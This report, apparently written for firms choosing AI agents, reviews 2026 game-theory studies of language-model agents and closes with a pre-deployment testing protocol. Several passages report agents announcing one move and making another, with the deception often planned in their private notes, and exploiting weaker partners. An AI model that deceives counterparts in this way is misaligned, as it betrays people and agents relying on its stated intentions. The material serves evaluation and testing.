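Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested whether models make the moves they announce. Five agents played each game for ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced its intended move to the others in turn, and then chose its actual move. Announcing a move did not reduce an agent's payoff or bind it to that move, and the prompt told the agents to maximize their own outcome. After each round, the agents saw everyone's announcements and moves and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5.

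The table shows how often the final move differed from the announcement when all five agents ran on the same model. Figures are percentages from 20 trials.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a restaurant bill | 97 | 27 | 98 |
| El Farol bar | 49 | 37 | 99 |
| Shared fishery | 74 | 54 | 10 |
| Volunteering | 29 | 62 | 66 |
| Public Goods | 26 | 20 | 88 |
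| Weakest link | 15 | 0 | 25 |

A single honesty score for each model would hide differences between games. Llama was the most honest of the three models in the fishery game and the least honest in the other five.

The restaurant game also shows that honesty and cooperation are separate. The diners split the bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish, but everyone earns $3 if all order cheaply and $2 if nobody does. Claude broke its announcement every time in round one and in only 6 per cent of cases in round two. Its payoff stayed at about $2 throughout, so the agents were still ordering the expensive dish but now usually said so. Llama usually announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, and its groups earned $2.99. A buyer who counted only broken announcements would therefore prefer a model that announces its defection to one that cooperates after announcing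 it won't.

Claude became more cooperative in the Public Goods game. Each player had 5 tokens and the multiplier was 1.5, so the average payoff was 5 plus half the average contribution. Claude's payoffs imply that it contributed nothing in round one and about 2.1 tokens by round ten. Llama's contribution fell from about 2.0 tokens to 0.4. GPT-5.2 briefly reached about 1 token and then went back to almost nothing, though by then it was announcing its moves truthfully.

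Where models broke their word most often, they had already written the deception into their private plans in more than 90 per cent of cases. Shi and colleagues call this premeditation, but they caution that a written plan may not reflect how a model reaches its decision. The planning prompt also had separate questions for what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

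Mixed groups had the clearest losers. In the restaurant game, one Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned $0.82 a round, while the others averaged $2.37. One Llama agent among four Claude agents earned $0.02, while the others averaged $2.62. Llama tended to order cheaply when the others announced they would, but the others then ordered the expensive dish. Letting Llama announce last, after hearing the others, made its losses worse.

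This weakness depends on the group as well as the model. When two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, Llama earned $2.85 more than GPT-5.2, but with three Claude agents instead, Llama still lost heavily. In the other five games, the gaps between Llama and a GPT-5.2 or Claude majority were mostly much smaller. The model that did well in groups of its own copies was often the easiest to exploit in mixed groups, which a firm would miss if it tested the model only with copies of itself.

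Models also break promises made for them. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of single-round games, assigned each model an announcement and then let it choose its move. Nine models departed from the announcement in 56.6 per cent of scenarios on average. Because the models had not chosen the announcements, the result is better evidence of how little weight they give to a stated intention than of whether they keep their own promises.

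A sincere promise can also fail if the agent can't carry it out. *Empty Commitments* (2026) applies this old idea from the philosophy of language to agents whose abilities depend on their deployment. A seller's agent that offers a refund without access to the payment system has made an empty promise, however cooperative its profile. The buyer needs to check the agent's abilities as well as its tendencies.

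### Do the rules matter more than the model?

If promises are unreliable, the buyer may gain more from changing the rules than from finding a better model. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of rules across four games: a Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player Public Goods game, the Traveler's Dilemma and a Trust Game. Six models played in every combination, with three repeats, and each was prompted to maximize its own total points.

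In single-round games with no added rules, the five newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, but only about 20 per cent of the time in the Public Goods game. The defectors included Qwen3-30B and a version of Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned off, so reasoning can't be the only cause of free-riding. The selfish goal in the prompt may explain much of it.

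The researchers then added one of four kinds of rules.

- Under repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round and saw the last three rounds.
- Under reputation, players met new partners each round and saw those partners' recent records. A fuller version also showed how the partners' earlier partners had behaved.
- A mediator could choose moves on behalf of any player who asked it to. The players knew its full plan in advance.
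- A contract moved points between players depending on what they did, and the game enforced it automatically.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. A good mediator cooperates for everyone if all players delegate to it, and otherwise defects for those who delegated. This means nobody can exploit a player who delegates.

A good contract makes cooperation the better move whatever the partner does. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a contract gives each player who cooperates 2 points from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out. If only one does, the cooperator ends up with 2 points and the defector with 1. A player therefore always earns 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

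Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these rules except the simpler reputation system can sustain cooperation among selfish players who think ahead, if the game is likely enough to continue. They prove a weaker version of the result for the simpler system. In practice, how well the rules worked varied widely. The table shows payoffs averaged over the four games, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. Each model's score is its own payoff against all the others.

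| Rules | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 7 | 11 | 9 | 13 | 14 | −13 | 9 |
| Repetition | 59 | 62 | 63 | 65 | 59 | 50 | 54 |
| Reputation, simple | 32 | 38 | 28 | 20 | 33 | 34 | 40 |
| Reputation, fuller | 23 | 27 | 15 | 9 | 28 | 26 | 32 |
| Mediator | 70 | 86 | 87 | 85 | 76 | 24 | 58 |
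| Contract | 80 | 56 | 106 | 114 | 83 | 45 | 78 |

The rules appear to matter far more than the model. Moving from a single round to contracts raises the average payoff by 73 points. Averaged over the six rows, the five newer models differ by only about 6 points, and GPT-4o scores 17 points below the lowest of them.

But this comparison understates how much the choice of model matters. A model's payoff depends on its partners, so an exploiter can score as well as a cooperator while lowering everyone else's score. In a better test from the same study, the researchers simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more. In repeated games, this switching raised the average payoff from 59 to 99 without any change in the rules. That gain of 40 points is not much less than the 52 points that repetition had added to the single-round game.

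In the single-round game, the same switching process lowered the average payoff from 7 to 2 because defectors earned more. So the rules determined whether switching favoured cooperation, and the mix of models determined how much of the possible gain the population achieved. With mediators and contracts, the payoff reached 100.

The best rules also depend on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, repetition alone achieved 77 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 84 per cent for contracts. In the Trust Game, repetition did better than contracts. In the three-player Public Goods game, repetition achieved only 33 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for contracts. Two firms that expect to deal with each other for years may therefore gain little from a contract, while a group that shares a resource probably needs one.

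The results for reputation are discouraging for the buyer, since most marketplaces offer ratings. The models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no history. They cooperated slightly less still when given more information about the partner's past partners. By contrast, an earlier experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues suggests that people give more under indirect reciprocity than when they deal with the same partner.

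Contracts are risky for an agreeable agent. Claude scored only 56 under contracts, mostly because it earned less in the Public Goods game than it would have if everyone had defected. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". Its result varied greatly between runs, so a few bad agreements may explain the low score, but a buyer should still limit what an agent can give up in a contract.

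### Contracts that someone enforces

A buyer who pays before delivery faces what economists call the hold-up problem, in which one side does its part first and then depends on the other to keep the bargain. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) built a game around this problem in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. Two copies of a model cross a board of red and blue squares, using a chip of the matching colour for each move. Each starts with two green chips for the start and goal squares, and its other chips are all one colour, so on many boards at least one player can't finish without help.

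In one version, a player can promise to pay for the other's later moves and then not pay. In another, the players negotiate a contract before the game starts, and a program carries it out. If a player lacks the chips to honour the contract, they immediately score zero. A third version leaves the agreement in ordinary language, and a separate model judges which moves it covers. Wyse and colleagues report that such contracts can improve cooperation more than ordinary trading does.

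Enforcement is simple in these games because the program records every move. A marketplace would need a reliable record of what each seller delivered, and a dispute about quality is harder to settle than one about a missing chip. A buyer can still ask to pay into escrow, where a third party holds the money until the goods arrive. The buyer can then believe the seller's promise without any evidence about the seller's model.

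### What changes when the stakes are high?

The games so far involved points or small sums. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 single-round scenarios about serious risks such as military escalation, election manipulation and medical malpractice. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. The scenarios cover six kinds of games, and 490 scenarios are Prisoner's Dilemmas.

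Across 15 models, agents chose the outcome that was best for both sides combined in 61 per cent of cases. The models differed most in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table shows how often two copies of a model both cooperated.

| Model | Both cooperated |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% |
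| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in most of these scenarios but almost never in the single-round games of Tewolde and colleagues. The story in each scenario seems to explain the difference, since the models defected in about 91 per cent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas when Cobben and colleagues removed it and showed only the payoffs. Keeping the story but adding numerical payoffs had a smaller effect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, it lowered the share of best joint outcomes by 10.6 percentage points on average, and by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family and Gemini 3 Flash, but it hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5.

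These scores may measure caution as much as cooperation. In the weapons scenario, the cooperative choice also sounds safer, so a model trained to avoid harm might choose it without considering the other player. A model that limits weapons may still bargain hard over prices. The results are therefore more useful for choosing a high-stakes advisory system than a purchasing agent.

Cobben and colleagues also tried to improve outcomes by describing new rules in the scenarios. The average gain across six models ranged from 3 points for binding agreements, or "contracts", to 31 for a mediator. Tewolde and colleagues found strong results for contracts, but they tested a different kind. In the study by Cobben and colleagues, a contract fixed certain moves and involved no payments, and the models had no part in writing it. The mediator privately recommended a move to each side instead of acting for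 them.

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each would rather the other swerved. Some of the rules made crashes more common, raising the rate from 6 per cent to 38 per cent with binding agreements and to 26 per cent with non-binding messages. Models often went straight when told that the other driver would swerve, so a believable promise to give way can lead to exploitation. A buyer's agent should promise to cooperate only on terms that require the seller to cooperate too.

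The two studies also suggest that the rules matter more than the model when agents see bare payoffs and have a selfish goal. Under those conditions the newer models all defected, and only a change of rules could help. When the game was framed as a story, the choice between Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast made a difference of 96 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, three times the average gain from the best rule. Commercial agents will often resemble the first case, with explicit prices and an instruction to serve their owner. A firm that can set quotas, use escrow or enforce a contract should probably do that first, then choose among the models that work well under those rules.

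### How to test a model before deployment

A buyer can measure most of what the published profiles leave uncertain. The test should use the real deployment's prompt, language, tools and temperature, and describe the real task instead of a textbook game, because a model may assume that the usual strategy applies to a familiar game. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) flipped the payoffs of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and Mistral-Nemo, a small open-weight model, still opened with cooperation in at least 85 per cent of games because it made that assumption. GPT-4o switched to defection in 70 per cent of games when it answered directly, but in only 35 per cent when it reasoned first. The buyer should therefore also test a version of the task with changed incentives.

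The partners should include a copy of the model, the other models it is likely to meet, and a few fixed programs. Affonso lists 13 programs for cooperation games, but some are similar, such as tit-for-tat and "mirror", which both copy the other player's last move. Using all 13 would therefore give too much weight to some kinds of partners. A constant cooperator, a constant defector and tit-for-tat are enough to begin with. They show whether the model exploits a weak partner, whether an exploiter profits from the model, and whether the model can keep cooperation going.

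To test recovery, the tester should change one cooperative move to a defection after a few rounds of mutual cooperation, altering the partner's move in some matches and the model's own move in others. The history should show the altered move as if the player had chosen it, as it would if a faulty tool had caused the change. The tester then counts the rounds until both players cooperate again, and repeats the test with two altered moves in case the model forgives only once.

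The tester should also run each match in two versions, one with an announced last round and one with an unknown end. Last-round moves are hard to interpret unless the tester sorts them by the partner's move in the previous round. If the agents can talk, the tester should ask for an explicit promise about the last round and record both the promise and the move. An openly stated plan to defect is honest, but it still makes a model unsuitable for a deployment that depends on its cooperation.

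The number of matches needed depends on how serious a failure would be. If a model keeps its promise in all of 50 independent matches, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 matches without a failure. The tester should vary the details of the task so that the matches are independent.

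Such tests are cheap. Shi and colleagues estimated that about 168,000 calls to Claude Opus 4.6 cost $1,125, or less than a cent each. At that price, 1,000 ten-round matches against fixed programs would cost about $70, though the longer prompts in a real deployment would cost more.

The firm should decide before testing what counts as a pass. For its own agents, that might mean nearly all pairs cooperate again within three rounds of an accidental defection. For a buyer's agent, it might mean that a constant defector earns clearly less against it than a cooperator does, and that the agent almost never defects against a cooperative partner in the last round.

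The firm should then save the whole test and rerun it whenever the model's version changes. Cooperation can change sharply between generations, as it did in OpenAI's Mini models. Models can also be withdrawn: two of the 15 that Cobben and colleagues tested were no longer available by the time they repeated their runs. Where the provider allows it, the firm should stay on a fixed version until the new one has passed the test.
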